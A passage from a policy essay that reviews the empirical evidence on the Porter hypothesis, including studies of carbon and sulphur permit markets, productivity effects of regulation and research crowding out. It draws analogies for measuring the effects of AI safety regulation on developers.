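Many newer studies measure regulation by an index of how strict a country's policies are, instead of by compliance spending. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for instance, scores countries from 0 to 6 based on their pollution taxes, emission limits and support for clean technology. A firm's age or efficiency does not affect its country's score, but its lobbying might. Governments may find it easier to tighten rules on industries that already have clean technology, while dirty industries may persuade governments not to tighten theirs. Innovation would then be a cause of strict policy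 as well as a result.

Studies that compare whole countries are hard to interpret. Eugster (2021), in *The Impact of Environmental Policy on Clean Innovation*, found that tighter environmental policies since the early 1990s contributed significantly to the growth of clean energy innovation. Benatti and colleagues object that the policy changes in the data were not independent of whatever else was happening in those countries, so the link may not be causal.

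### The European carbon market

A policy with a known starting date and clear limits on whom it covers allows a better comparison. The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, has both. It limits the total emissions of the installations it covers and lets their owners trade permits to emit. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used it to test whether regulation increased patenting. Benatti and colleagues describe their study as among those with more robust evidence of causation.

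The design depends on a legal rule that the carbon market covers an installation based on its size, not the size of the company that owns it. One company may own a single large boiler above the threshold, while another with the same sales and total capacity owns two smaller boilers below it. Only the first has to buy permits, although the two companies may be alike in every way that matters for research.

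Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched companies inside the carbon market with similar companies outside it, then compared how their patenting changed. This difference-in-differences design avoids crediting the market with the effects of changes that affected both groups alike, such as a rise in energy prices.

The European carbon market increased low-carbon innovation among the companies it covered, but Calel and Dechezleprêtre judged that its overall effect on innovation was weak. A policy can clearly affect the companies it covers but do little for a technology as a whole. For instance, if the covered companies file a tenth of all low-carbon patents, a 20% increase in their patenting raises the total by only 2%.

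Matching leaves out any company so large that no uncovered company resembles it, so the results may not hold for the biggest polluters. Uncovered companies may also respond to the market, for example by developing cleaner equipment to sell to covered ones, and the comparison would then understate the effect. Finally, the results come from one policy, under which firms could choose between cutting emissions and buying permits. A rule without that choice might have had a larger or smaller effect.

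### Additional research or displaced research

A rise in clean patents does not reveal whether a firm gave up other research to achieve it. Consider a firm that files 10 clean patents and 90 others before a rule arrives, and would have gone on doing so without it:

| | Clean patents | Other patents | All patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After, if clean research is additional | 14 | 90 | 104 |
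| After, if clean research replaces other research | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| After, if other compliance work also takes up researchers' time | 14 | 80 | 94 |

Clean patents rise by 4 in each case, so all three outcomes confirm the weak version, even though the firm in the third case invents less overall than it did before. Verdolini (2018) therefore argues for studying innovation as a whole, noting that the link between environmental policy and green innovation is already well established.

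Compliance work can plausibly displace research because a firm has a limited number of engineers and cannot always borrow to hire more. Gray and Shadbegian (1998) found that stricter air and water rules influenced which technology American paper mills chose, and tended to divert their investment from productivity to pollution control. That investment was in plant and machinery, not research, but compliance can divert money from a research budget in the same way.

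*Policy-Induced Environmental Technology and Inventive Efforts* compares German firms that introduced environmental technology because of regulation with otherwise similar firms, and reports some evidence that the regulated firms spent less on other research and innovation. The study covers only short-term effects, so it does not show whether firms cancelled their other projects or only postponed them. Popp and Newell (2012), as summarised by Benatti and colleagues, found that patents for alternative energy crowded out other patents within the same firm.

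Calel and Dechezleprêtre reached the opposite conclusion about the carbon market. They found that overall innovation increased among covered companies, with no sign that low-carbon patents had replaced others.

Displaced research is not always a loss to society. Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied the car industry and found that when fuel prices rose, clean innovations replaced innovations in combustion engines. This shift is part of the purpose for a government that wants fewer emissions, but it may still cost a carmaker money if the abandoned engine would have sold well. Whether it does depends on what each project was worth, which patent counts don't measure. Jiang and Tol (2026) name the two possibilities in the subtitle of *Environmental regulation, green innovation, and productivity*: "Crowding-out or reallocation?"

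### Three million European firms

Country and industry averages can hide very different responses by individual firms, so several recent studies use firm-level data, including *Environmental regulation, induced innovation, and greener transition* (Kang, Choi and Chung, 2026). Benatti and colleagues examined more than three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain between 2003 and 2019. They counted clean and other patents separately to test for crowding out.

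Benatti and colleagues measured stringency with the OECD index, which has the same value for every firm in a country. To find out which firms a new policy would affect most, they needed to know how much each one polluted, but few firms report this. They trained a machine-learning model on about 35,000 firms with known emissions, then used it to sort the rest into ten emissions groups based on their sector, size and accounts. If regulation causes innovation, firms in the four highest-emitting groups should respond more than those in the other six. The researchers tracked patents for five years after each tightening of policy, because research takes time.

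An increase of one percentage point in the index raised high polluters' clean patenting by about 0.5% relative to low polluters, with the largest effect after three years. Firms that had patented before accounted for most of the increase. Their other patents did not change significantly, and Benatti and colleagues conclude that clean innovation does not necessarily crowd out other innovation.

This is good evidence against large-scale displacement of patented research, but small losses could cancel the gain because most of the patents in the sample were not clean. If a group of firms files 10 clean patents for every 90 others, a 0.5% increase in clean patents adds 0.05 of a patent, which a fall of about 0.06% in the others would cancel. A study would need to be extremely precise to rule out a fall that small.

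Patents also don't capture a lot of research. Only 1.34% of the firms in the sample reported a patent at any time. Firms often don't patent small improvements to a product or a production line, and these may be the projects they drop first when their engineers have to work on compliance. The Austrian paint and adhesive makers that Roediger-Schluga studied, for example, could have dropped much of this work because of the solvent limits without any change in their patents.

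The index also counts subsidies as stringency, so research grants and guaranteed prices for renewable electricity raise a country's score just as emission limits do, even though a grant pays a firm to innovate rather than forcing it to adapt. Part of the 0.5% therefore reflects public money. But the weak version does not depend on the subsidies, because Benatti and colleagues also looked at standards separately and found that the largest reforms raised clean patenting by almost 10% among high polluters relative to low polluters.

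The effect largely disappears in national data. Across 15 euro-area countries, stricter policy mostly had no significant effect on the environmental share of patents. One possible reason is that few firms patent, and the national figures also include universities and public bodies. The country comparison is weaker evidence about cause, but it suggests that a rule can change what the most exposed firms invent without visibly changing what the country invents overall.

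### Green rules and total research in Spain

In the Banque de France working paper *The Impact of "Green Regulation" on Firms' Innovation*, Mora-Sanguinetti, Peñasco and Spruk (2025) use a broader outcome, the total research spending of businesses in Spain's 17 regions from 2008 to 2022. This total would fall if firms cut other research by more than they added. The paper measures regulation with a count of renewable-energy rules that earlier researchers compiled by searching national and regional official gazettes for key phrases.

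In their main estimates, Mora-Sanguinetti and colleagues found that a 1% increase in national rules was associated with a 0.12 to 0.13% increase in business research spending and a 0.08 to 0.11% increase in employment of research staff. Regional rules had no significant effect. They suggest that firms may benefit less when different levels of government issue overlapping or inconsistent rules, although they did not measure inconsistency.

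The national figure is close to Jaffe and Palmer's 0.15%, but the two measure different things. A count of rules treats a minor amendment and a major ban alike, and this count also includes rules that grant subsidies. The comparison is also weaker than the one for the carbon market. Every Spanish region faces the same national rules in a given year, so the estimate compares years with many new national rules to years with few. The researchers control for regional output, employment, investment and productivity, but other national changes at the same time could still affect the result.

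A more demanding test, which accounts for past spending and the possibility that innovation influences regulation, gives mixed results. A 1% increase in national rules is still estimated to raise research spending, by about 0.12% once the response has fully built up. But Mora-Sanguinetti and colleagues' wider measure of innovation spending, which includes design, staff training, software and marketing, falls by 0.18% in the year after the same increase and shows no clear cumulative effect. Firms may have paid for some of the extra research by cutting other innovative work, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

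### What the average of 58 papers covers

In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation had, on average, a positive effect on green innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites this meta-analysis in its case for regulating AI.

The outcome in these papers is green innovation only, so their average result would be just as positive if every green project had replaced another project of equal value. That average therefore can't be used to estimate the "displaced research" term in the net-cost sum.

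Zhang and colleagues also found that results varied by type of country and level of analysis, which fits the contrast between firms and countries in the euro area. If many of the 58 papers measure stringency by compliance spending, the problem with the old and new factories also affects their average.

The evidence for the weak version is nonetheless fairly strong. Studies using survey answers, patent counts and a size threshold in a carbon market have quite different flaws, but all find that regulated firms develop more of the technology that helps them comply. Their findings conflict on whether this work displaces other research, which may partly reflect real differences between firms. A large company with spare cash can add a research team, while a small one has to reassign its existing team.

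### Counting safety research after an AI rule

If a government required AI developers to test their systems for dangerous behaviour, a rise in safety papers or patents would be the equivalent of a rise in green patents. Measured against a suitable comparison group, that rise would confirm the weak version for AI. It would not show that the rule had increased research overall, let alone that it had paid for itself.

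Suppose a developer has 200 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety. After a new rule, 40 do, and the company publishes twice as many safety papers. The additional 20 may be new employees, or they may previously have been working on ways to make the company's models cheaper to run. The publication record would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing how the developer divided its staff and computing power between projects before and after the rule. Outsiders rarely have these figures, so a regulator that wanted to know what its rule had cost would have to ask for them.

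Papers and patents are also easy to relabel. A team that reduces false answers in a chatbot might call the same work product quality one year and safety the next, if a law gives the company a reason to report more safety research. Environmental economists have some protection against this because patent offices assign the codes that mark a patent as green, but no comparable office classifies AI research.

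A law that applies only to developers above a certain size would in principle allow the kind of comparison that Calel and Dechezleprêtre made, but few developers build the most capable models, and those just below the threshold may have much smaller budgets and different products. Researchers could instead compare the teams a rule affects most with other teams in the same company, but teams share staff and computing power, so one team may gain at the expense of those it is compared with.

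Whether displacement is a loss would also depend on who is judging, as it does with combustion engines. If a safety rule drew researchers away from making models more powerful, the developer would see the slower progress as a loss, while a government that feared more powerful models might see it as a benefit.

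## Does the innovation repay the cost?

The strong version of the Porter hypothesis is that a rule leads companies to develop new technology, and that this technology more than repays the cost of complying, including the value of any research that compliance displaced. Economists usually test this by checking whether total factor productivity (output relative to all measured inputs) ends up higher than it would have been without the rule.

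### Early losses at power plants and paper mills

Limits on sulphur dioxide slowed productivity growth at American power companies in the 1970s. In *Environmental regulations and productivity growth* (1983), Frank Gollop and Mark Roberts studied 56 electric utilities from 1973 to 1979. They measured stringency by combining the legal limit, the extent of enforcement and the amount each utility would have emitted without a limit, rather than by using compliance spending. Where the limits forced utilities to cut emissions, productivity grew 0.59 percentage points a year more slowly. Ambec and colleagues give the reduction as 43%, which implies that growth fell from about 1.4% a year to 0.8%. Most of the extra cost came from buying low-sulphur fuel. A utility that complies by burning different coal is unlikely to discover a better way to generate electricity, so it has little to offset the higher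 price.

Paper mills also did badly. Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian used data on 116 American mills from 1979 to 1990 and found that those with higher pollution-control costs were significantly less productive, particularly integrated mills, which make their own pulp. But compliance spending is a poor measure of stringency here too, since a badly run mill may overspend on pollution control.

This objection applies less to Dylan Rassier and Dietrich Earnhart's study of 73 American chemical firms, because they measured regulation by the discharge limits in each firm's wastewater permits. Between 1995 and 2001, tighter limits lowered the firms' return on sales.

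Higher productivity does not always mean higher profit. Ambec and colleagues report that stricter regulation of Mexican food processors raised their productivity but lowered their profits. Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw's model of old and new machines shows the same combination.

### The Los Angeles oil refineries

The best-known evidence for the strong version comes from oil refineries around Los Angeles, a region with some of the worst air and strictest rules in the United States. *Environmental Regulation And Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 2001) compared these refineries with refineries elsewhere between 1979 and 1992. On average, each new local rule cost a refinery $3 million at first and another $5 million when regulators tightened it.

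In the working-paper version, Berman and Bui (1998) calculated productivity from physical quantities of crude oil, petrol and other products, valued at fixed prices. Fixed prices prevent a jump in the price of petrol from looking like an improvement in refining. The table shows output divided by inputs.

| Refineries | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
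| All of California | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| United States | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Between 1987 and 1992, when Los Angeles refineries were spending heavily on compliance, their productivity rose by 3 points while the national figure fell by 2, a difference-in-differences estimate of a 5-point gain. Compliance cost about 2% of the value of output in those years, so productivity would have fallen by about 2 points if the spending had only made the air cleaner.

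However, the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 7 points, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain, and about 40% of refinery inputs are missing from the 1987 records. A comparison starting in 1982 avoids the missing data and also gives 5 points, but one starting in 1977 gives zero, because Los Angeles and the country as a whole both gained 2 points by 1992. Refineries across California gained 7 points between 1987 and 1992, more than those in Los Angeles alone. The Los Angeles rules cannot explain the statewide gain, although the missing records make this comparison uncertain too.

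The evidence for a real effect comes partly from interviews. Managers and engineers told Berman and Bui that they had carefully redesigned production to comply, for example by generating electricity from waste gases. Refineries elsewhere had not made the same changes, perhaps because the equipment was expensive and unproven and they did not know whether similar rules would apply to them. By waiting, they could learn from the Los Angeles refineries which changes worked.

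Strict rules seem to have cost the Los Angeles refineries much less than their compliance bills would suggest, but reviews have sometimes overstated this result. Ambec and colleagues say the refineries had significantly higher productivity than others. In the working paper's fixed-price figures, the refineries had narrowed the gap but were still slightly behind in 1992.

### American factories under the Clean Air Act

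Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used far more data, with nearly 1.2 million observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. They assume that a rule diverts part of a factory's labour and capital to compliance:

productivity = A × l^α × k^(1 − α)

Here *l* and *k* are the shares of labour and capital that still go into making goods for sale, *α* is the weight of labour in production, and *A* is how effectively the factory uses what remains. Suppose *α* is 0.7 and a rule diverts 2% of the labour and 5% of the capital. Productivity falls by about 2.9%. The strong version would hold in this factory only if the effort to comply raised *A* by more than about 3%.

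The US government classified every county each year by whether its air met national standards for ozone, sulphur dioxide, particulates and carbon monoxide. When a county failed the standard for a pollutant, factories that emitted a lot of it faced stricter rules. Greenstone and colleagues could therefore compare the same factory before and after its county's status changed, and use cleaner factories in the same county to account for local booms and slumps. Wind also carried pollution into many counties from elsewhere, so a county could fail for reasons that had little to do with its own factories.

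Among polluting factories that stayed open, the stricter rules lowered productivity by 2.6%. This understates the loss, partly because the factories the rules hurt most were more likely to close and disappear from the data. Failing a standard raised a polluting factory's chance of closing in a given year by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.7%.

Closures distort the result because they can make the surviving factories look better than the original group did. If 100 factories are ranked by the change in their productivity, with the worst first, the middle is at about the 50th factory. If the worst six close, the middle of the remaining group is at about the 53rd. Greenstone and colleagues used actual closure rates to estimate the size of this gap, assuming that the factories that closed had done worse than the median. Their correction raises the loss from 2.6% to about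 3.3%.

Price increases hide another part of the loss because the data recorded revenue, not physical output. If a factory makes 4% less from the same inputs but charges 1.4% more, its revenue falls by only about 2.6%. American industries do seem to raise prices in this way, typically by about 0.35% for each 1% fall in productivity. Ready-mixed concrete is one of the few products for which the researchers had physical quantities. Concrete makers under the stricter rules appeared to lose only 0.6% when measured by revenue. But they had raised prices by 2.7%, and the amount of concrete they made from the same inputs had fallen by about 3.3%, though this last estimate is imprecise.

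With both corrections, the loss is 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, equal to 8.8% of manufacturing profits. The price correction gives a better measure of lost efficiency, but customers paid part of that loss through higher prices. Even without the price correction, the average regulated factory was well short of breaking even.

The average combines industries with very different results. Productivity fell by about 17% among makers of organic chemicals, barely changed at oil refineries and rose by 2.5% at pulp and paper mills. The refinery result fits the modest reading of the Los Angeles evidence. The paper mill result conflicts with Gray and Shadbegian's finding, possibly because Greenstone and colleagues measured regulation by a county's legal status rather than by each mill's spending.

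Many of the rules required factories to install particular equipment, so a defender of Porter could say that they were strict but not well designed. The study is therefore strong evidence about the regulation American factories faced, but weaker evidence about what better rules might have achieved.

### Gains that take years to arrive

Two studies of manufacturing in Quebec show that comparing rules and productivity in the same year can miss much of the rules' effect. The studies shared two authors, Paul Lanoie and Michel Patry, and both measured regulation by investment in pollution-control equipment relative to total cost. The earlier study, published in 1998, covered 1985 to 1988 and found that regulation significantly reduced productivity growth.

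In the later study, published in 2008, Lanoie and colleagues followed 17 industries from 1985 to 1994 and allowed up to four years for the effects to appear. Ambec and colleagues report that productivity fell in the first year, rose slightly in the second and rose more in the third and fourth, more than making up for the initial fall. The effect was larger in industries that faced strong outside competition.

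The following figures are invented but follow the same pattern. A plant uses 100 units of inputs a year, and its productivity would have stayed at 100 without the rule.

| Year after the rule | Change during the year | Productivity | Total output gained or lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 98.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 98.3 | −3.7 |
| 3 | +1.0 | 99.3 | −4.4 |
| 4 | +1.2 | 100.5 | −3.9 |

A same-year comparison shows only the fall of 2. A comparison over four years shows a gain of 0.5, but by the end of the fourth year the plant has still made 3.9 fewer units in total than it would have without the rule. If its output stays at 100.5, it breaks even in year 12. Discounting future output at 8% a year delays that to around year 23. The Quebec industries regained their lost productivity within four years, but whether the rules repaid their cost depends on how long the gains lasted.

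Regulation may not have caused the later gains. An industry that expects to grow may replace its equipment early, including its pollution controls, and its growth would then look like a delayed benefit of regulation. Measuring effects over a longer period also does not always support Porter's view. When Greenstone and colleagues added the effects of the previous two years' rules, the loss among factories that had operated for at least three years grew from 1.7% to 3.1%.

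### From regulation to innovation to performance

Productivity may rise after a rule for reasons unrelated to innovation. To test each step from regulation through innovation to business performance, Lanoie and colleagues (2010) used the survey of more than 4,000 facilities in seven industrialised countries that had linked stricter regulation to more environmental innovation. They estimated separate equations for environmental innovation, environmental performance and business performance. Ambec and colleagues describe this as the first study to test every step.

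Lanoie and colleagues first predicted how much each facility would innovate, given the regulation it faced and other circumstances. They then tested whether this predicted innovation was linked to better business performance. Comparing innovative and less innovative facilities directly would not have been enough. Profitable facilities can afford more research, so their success might have caused their innovation rather than resulted from it.

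The innovation that regulation caused helped firms, but regulation also harmed business performance directly, and that harm was larger. For these facilities, the evidence supports Porter and van der Linde's claim that innovation can partly offset the cost of a rule, but not the claim that it more than repays that cost.

The survey covered each facility only once, in 2003, so it may have missed gains over the next few years that would have made the final balance less negative.

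### Why an industry can gain when its firms lose

Most estimates of regulation's effect on productivity or competitiveness are too uncertain to show whether the effect is positive or negative. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions and countries than in studies of plants, firms and industries, but in both groups the most likely result was statistically insignificant. An insignificant result does not rule out a real effect. The 5-point gain in Los Angeles was also statistically insignificant, and it would be worth a great deal of money if it were real.

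Cohen and Tubb consider this pattern consistent with the strong version, because innovation might make a whole country more competitive over time. But the average can also rise without any firm becoming more productive. Suppose an industry has two firms that each use 50 units of inputs. One produces 60 units of output and the other 40, so the industry's productivity is 100/100 = 1. A new rule then lowers both firms' productivity by 5%. The weaker firm closes, and the stronger one takes over 30 units of its inputs. The industry now turns 80 units of inputs into 80 × 1.14 = 91.2 units of output, so its productivity has risen by 14%, even though neither firm has invented anything and the surviving firm is less productive than before.

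If the other 20 units of inputs are put to better use elsewhere, the country may gain as well. The owners of the closed firm do not gain, so such a rule can benefit an economy without repaying the firms it regulates.

The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises research by Silvia Albrizio, Tomasz Koźluk and Vera Zipperer on industries in 17 countries and firms in 11. They averaged changes in environmental policy over the previous three years to allow for delayed effects. In the most advanced industries, productivity growth rose for a short time after policies became stricter, and there was no decline in any industry. Among firms, however, only the most productive fifth gained, while the least productive half lost.

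The firm data covered only firms that survived, whereas the industry data also reflected closures and new competitors. Albrizio and colleagues found that firms far behind their industry's leaders were less likely to survive, which suggests that closures explain at least part of the difference.

They probably do not fully explain the pattern in the meta-analysis, because Cohen and Tubb grouped industries with firms rather than with countries. Labour and capital may also have moved between industries. A country's figures include companies that make pollution-control equipment, which can sell more when rules become stricter.

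### European firms over five years

Recent European evidence is less favourable, even for whole countries. *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, uses the same six countries, policy index and estimates of firms' emissions as their study of patents. A large tightening of policy (one standard deviation of the index's changes) reduced high polluters' productivity growth by about 4 percentage points in total over five years, roughly a third of the growth a typical high polluter would have expected in that time. Low polluters lost nothing or gained slightly.

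Closures and new firms do not seem to have fully made up for these losses, because Benatti and colleagues also found a loss in national figures, which include both. Across 15 euro-area countries, a tightening of one standard deviation lowered productivity by 2.8 percentage points over five years in the countries with the highest emissions per person.

The main exception was government support for green technology, such as research subsidies. High polluters' productivity fell at first and later rose. This only weakly supports the strong version, because taxpayers had covered part of the cost.

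Some high polluters lost much less than others. Already being productive helped most, and a firm one standard deviation more productive than average avoided the loss entirely. Firms that relied less on debt or had more patents also lost less. Very large firms gained after three years, but size alone helped only a little, since 3,300 more employees offset only about a tenth of the loss. A firm's age made no difference.

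Benatti and colleagues reject the strong version for firms in general, but they note that five years may be too short a test, because clean patents rose after policies became stricter and the new technology might take longer to improve production.

### Firms in China

China provides some of the best recent evidence for the strong version. In 1998, it began requiring firms in about half of its prefectures (the administrative districts below provinces) to control sulphur dioxide or adopt cleaner technology. *Greening to grow* (Lu and Pless, 2026) compares firms in these prefectures with firms elsewhere, before and after the rule. The rule raised regulated firms' productivity by about 5% in less polluting industries, but in more polluting industries their productivity did not change relative to that of unregulated firms.

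The result for the dirtier industries is notable because these firms had the most to pay. If they kept up with unregulated firms, they probably saved about as much as they spent on compliance. But the clear gains went to firms that could comply relatively cheaply. This fits poorly with Porter and van der Linde's suggestion that a stricter rule can cost a firm less in the end, although being in a cleaner industry is not the same as being under a laxer rule.

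Part of the gain came from weak firms closing, as labour, capital and sales moved to more productive ones. But surviving firms also replaced old machinery and got more out of their materials, which is the kind of improvement Porter had in mind. Firms in cleaner industries grew as they modernised, while those in dirtier industries modernised without growing. Private firms accounted for most of the closures and improvements. State-owned companies changed less, perhaps because the government protected them.

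The authorities had chosen prefectures partly for their poor air, so regulated areas may have been more industrial from the start. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) allows for lasting differences between prefectures and for separate trends in each. About 95% of the firms in the study had only one plant, so it is unlikely that many moved production to avoid the rule. The data run from 1996 to 2006, when the Chinese economy was changing rapidly, and many firms may have had outdated machinery and methods that were easy to improve. An American or European firm that had already modernised would have less to gain.

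Jiang and Tol studied a later period, 2010 to 2018, and only publicly listed companies. As in the seven-country survey, they used three equations to trace how regulation affects productivity through innovation. On average, environmental policies raised compliance costs and crowded out research spending, so the first step, from regulation to innovation, already looked weak.

Whether the remaining research made up for this depended on the firm. Green innovation brought the largest gains in companies with medium to high productivity. Among heavy polluters in that group, it raised productivity more than other innovation did, so moving researchers to green projects could leave the company better off. Companies that polluted little gained more from other kinds of innovation, so they had more to lose when compliance displaced that work. Jiang and Tol conclude that governments should direct support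 for green innovation to heavy polluters with medium to high productivity, and make the support depend on results that can be checked.

Productive firms that can afford to modernise are therefore the most likely to gain, though any gains usually take about three years or more to appear. Less productive heavy polluters tend to lose, often for at least five years, and some close. Results for cleaner firms vary. They gained in China after 1998, were hardly affected in Europe, and may lose if a rule diverts them from more profitable research.

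### Measuring repayment in AI

Testing the strong version on AI developers would raise the same problems. A developer's inputs are mainly researchers and computing power, but its output is hard to measure. If a safety rule made a model more expensive to run and the developer raised its price, revenue could hold up even though each chip was doing less useful work. Rising prices hid the losses of American concrete makers in the same way. AI models also improve quickly, so a regulated developer could become more productive every year and still fall behind similar unregulated ones.

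The timing of the test would matter a lot. A study of OpenAI's first alignment training for GPT-3, for example, would have missed the six months that the team could save when it repeated the work. But a developer may replace a model within a year or two, so improvements that help only that model have little time to pay for themselves. Tools, data and methods that the developer can reuse on later models are the most likely to repay their cost.

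A requirement that drove weaker developers out of business could raise developers' average productivity even if it cost every remaining developer money. Large developers with experienced safety teams would probably cope best, as productive and well-financed firms did in Europe. A regulator that surveyed only the surviving companies would overestimate how well developers had fared.

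## Which kinds of rule leave room for innovation

Many of the rules that lowered productivity in American factories told firms which equipment to install. Porter and van der Linde thought such rules stifled the savings they hoped for. Their three principles for better rules were to leave the method to industry, reward continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology, and leave firms as little uncertainty as possible.

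A technology standard breaks the first principle because it prescribes the method, such as a particular filter. A performance standard sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and lets the firm decide how to reach it. Porter and van der Linde preferred performance standards but thought that even these tend to "freeze a status quo", since a firm that has met the limit has no reason to go further. They therefore favoured taxes and tradable permits, which put a price on every ton of pollution. Their one exception was extremely hazardous pollution that requires immediate action, for which they accepted that prescribing a technology may be the best or only solution.

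### Sulphur dioxide before and after 1990

American policy on sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, changed from one approach to the other. Under the old standard, a power plant's scrubber (equipment that cleans its exhaust gas) had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from high-sulphur coal, or 70% from low-sulphur coal. Ambec and colleagues note that plants had no incentive to remove more.

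Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber and 10,000 tons with one that removes 90%. Its engineers then find a way to remove 95%, which would cut emissions by another 5,000 tons. Under the old standard, the plant earns nothing from this discovery. If it can sell permits at $200 a ton, the discovery is worth $1 million a year, and the plant will use it if it costs less than that.

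The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 created such a market. Congress capped total emissions, and the government gave power plants free permits measured in tons. A plant that emitted less than its permits allowed could sell its spare permits or save them. The programme began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units and expanded to about 3,200 in 2000. Between 1990 and 2004, power plants cut their emissions by 36% while generating 25% more electricity from coal (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*).

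It also cost far less than expected. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecast that it would cost $6.1 billion in 2010. By 1998 an industry research institute had lowered the estimate to $1.7 billion, and Resources for the Future to $1.1 billion.

Along with the programme's flexibility, Congress's deregulation of the railways in the 1980s lowered the cost of compliance, because it made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power plants. In the programme's first phase, 136 of the 263 units switched or blended fuels, and only 27 installed scrubbers. Those 27 units still accounted for 28% of the first-phase reduction by Chan and colleagues' estimate, and other estimates are higher. The coal would have become cheaper under any rule, but a rule that required scrubbers everywhere would have kept plants from taking advantage of it. Estimates of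 the programme's saving over various prescriptive alternatives range from 15 to 90%.

The economist Dallas Burtraw attributes a large part of the savings to innovation that a count of patents would mostly miss. *Innovation Under the Tradable Sulfur Dioxide Emission Permits Program* (Burtraw 2000) describes changes in how power companies organised themselves, generated electricity and bought fuel. Many of these changes were already under way, and the programme sped them up.

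The programme also changed who managed compliance. Engineers and chemists had usually handled environmental matters, but permits were worth money, so companies gave the job to financial executives. Ambec and colleagues suggest that these executives had more reason to reduce pollution, because each ton avoided meant one more permit to sell or one fewer to buy. This is a plausible case of a rule correcting a failure inside firms, since engineers who knew how to remove more sulphur now had colleagues in finance with a reason to listen.

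Even so, the programme was a net cost to the industry, as Ambec and colleagues report from Burtraw's work. It therefore supports the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, that flexible rules cause more innovation than prescriptive ones, but not the strong version. The harm it prevented justified the programme. Chan and colleagues estimate the health benefits at around $50 billion a year by 2010, many times what the industry spent.

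### Permits, taxes and the incentive to invent

Tradable permits do not necessarily encourage more invention than a fixed limit. Taylor (2005) reports legal scholar David Driesen's argument that trading probably weakens the overall incentive. Trading gives plants that can cut pollution cheaply a reason to do more than a uniform limit would require, but it gives plants with high costs an equal opportunity to do less.

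For example, suppose two plants must each cut 10 tons, and one can do so for $100 a ton and the other for $500. Under a fixed limit, an invention that made cuts free would save the second plant $5,000. If that plant can instead buy permits from the first at $200 a ton, the same invention saves it only $2,000. It could gain more if the invention let it cut further and sell permits. But the plant with the more expensive cuts can now buy permits instead of looking for a cheaper way to make them.

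Emissions trading makes the required cuts cheaper by shifting most of them to plants that can make them easily, so there is less need for invention. This is a problem only if invention is the goal. A regulator who wants new technology may have to accept a higher cost now.

A tax avoids part of the problem because it charges every plant the same amount per ton, and that amount does not fall when another plant finds a cheap way to cut. Ambec and colleagues cite Driesen's view that taxes provide a stronger incentive than either permits or traditional rules. Their main example is a charge on nitrogen oxides that Sweden introduced in 1992. Lena Höglund Isaksson studied 114 combustion plants from 1990 to 1996 and found that they made extensive reductions at little or no cost, with signs that they were learning and improving their technology. This fits the idea that plants had overlooked easy improvements,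 but it does not show that they earned more than they would have without the charge.

### Studies that compare kinds of rule

Few studies test the narrow version across countries, and their results conflict. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, counts only five earlier ones. One of them, Lanoie and colleagues' survey of companies in seven countries, found that companies were more likely to have a budget for environmental research if they considered performance standards important to their production. Technology standards and taxes made no significant difference. This supports letting firms choose how to meet a standard, but not replacing standards with taxes.

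The other four studies counted green patents and used the OECD's index to measure how strict the rules were. One found more patents where market-based rules, such as taxes and permits, were stricter. The other three found more where non-market rules, such as emission limits, were stricter. Of these three, two found no significant effect from market-based rules, and the third found fewer patents where those rules were stricter.

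Herzer argues that the index was misleading. The version these four studies used counted guaranteed prices for renewable electricity as a market-based rule and government research funding as a non-market one. Emission limits were also in the non-market category, so if a research grant led to a patent, the limits appeared to have worked. The patent counts also included inventions by public bodies, which the rules were not meant to motivate.

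Herzer's own study uses a revised index that puts government support in a separate category, and it measures private companies' spending on environmental research in 14 countries between 1990 and 2015. A one-point rise in the market-based index was associated with about 38% more spending. Non-market rules had no significant effect.

That result supports the narrow version, but it is based on only 176 yearly observations, with many gaps and none from the United States, Germany, France or Japan. A point on one index may also represent a much stricter rule than a point on the other. Herzer's non-market category combines performance standards with technology standards, so it cannot show which of the two is better. The case for leaving the method to firms therefore rests mainly on the sulphur programme and Lanoie and colleagues' survey. It is plausible, but much less well supported than the claim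 that rules cause innovation at all.

### Why uncertainty delays investment

A firm that does not know what a rule will require has a reason to wait. Suppose a proposed rule has an even chance of taking effect, and the firm could spend 10 now on technology that will be worth 24 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Investing now is worth 12 − 10 = 2 on average. If the firm waits for the decision, it spends the 10 only if the rule takes effect, so waiting is worth half of 14, or 7, minus whatever the delay costs. The firm will probably wait, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

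Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, argue that the effect of regulatory uncertainty on innovation is more consistent than any effect of regulation itself, and that small firms suffer most. One study they cite found that the first medical device in a new category spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the devices that follow it. The delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Part of the delay may arise because new kinds of device are hard to assess, but that alone would not explain why guidance shortens it. Some of their other evidence is less relevant, such as a study of uncertainty about monetary policy.

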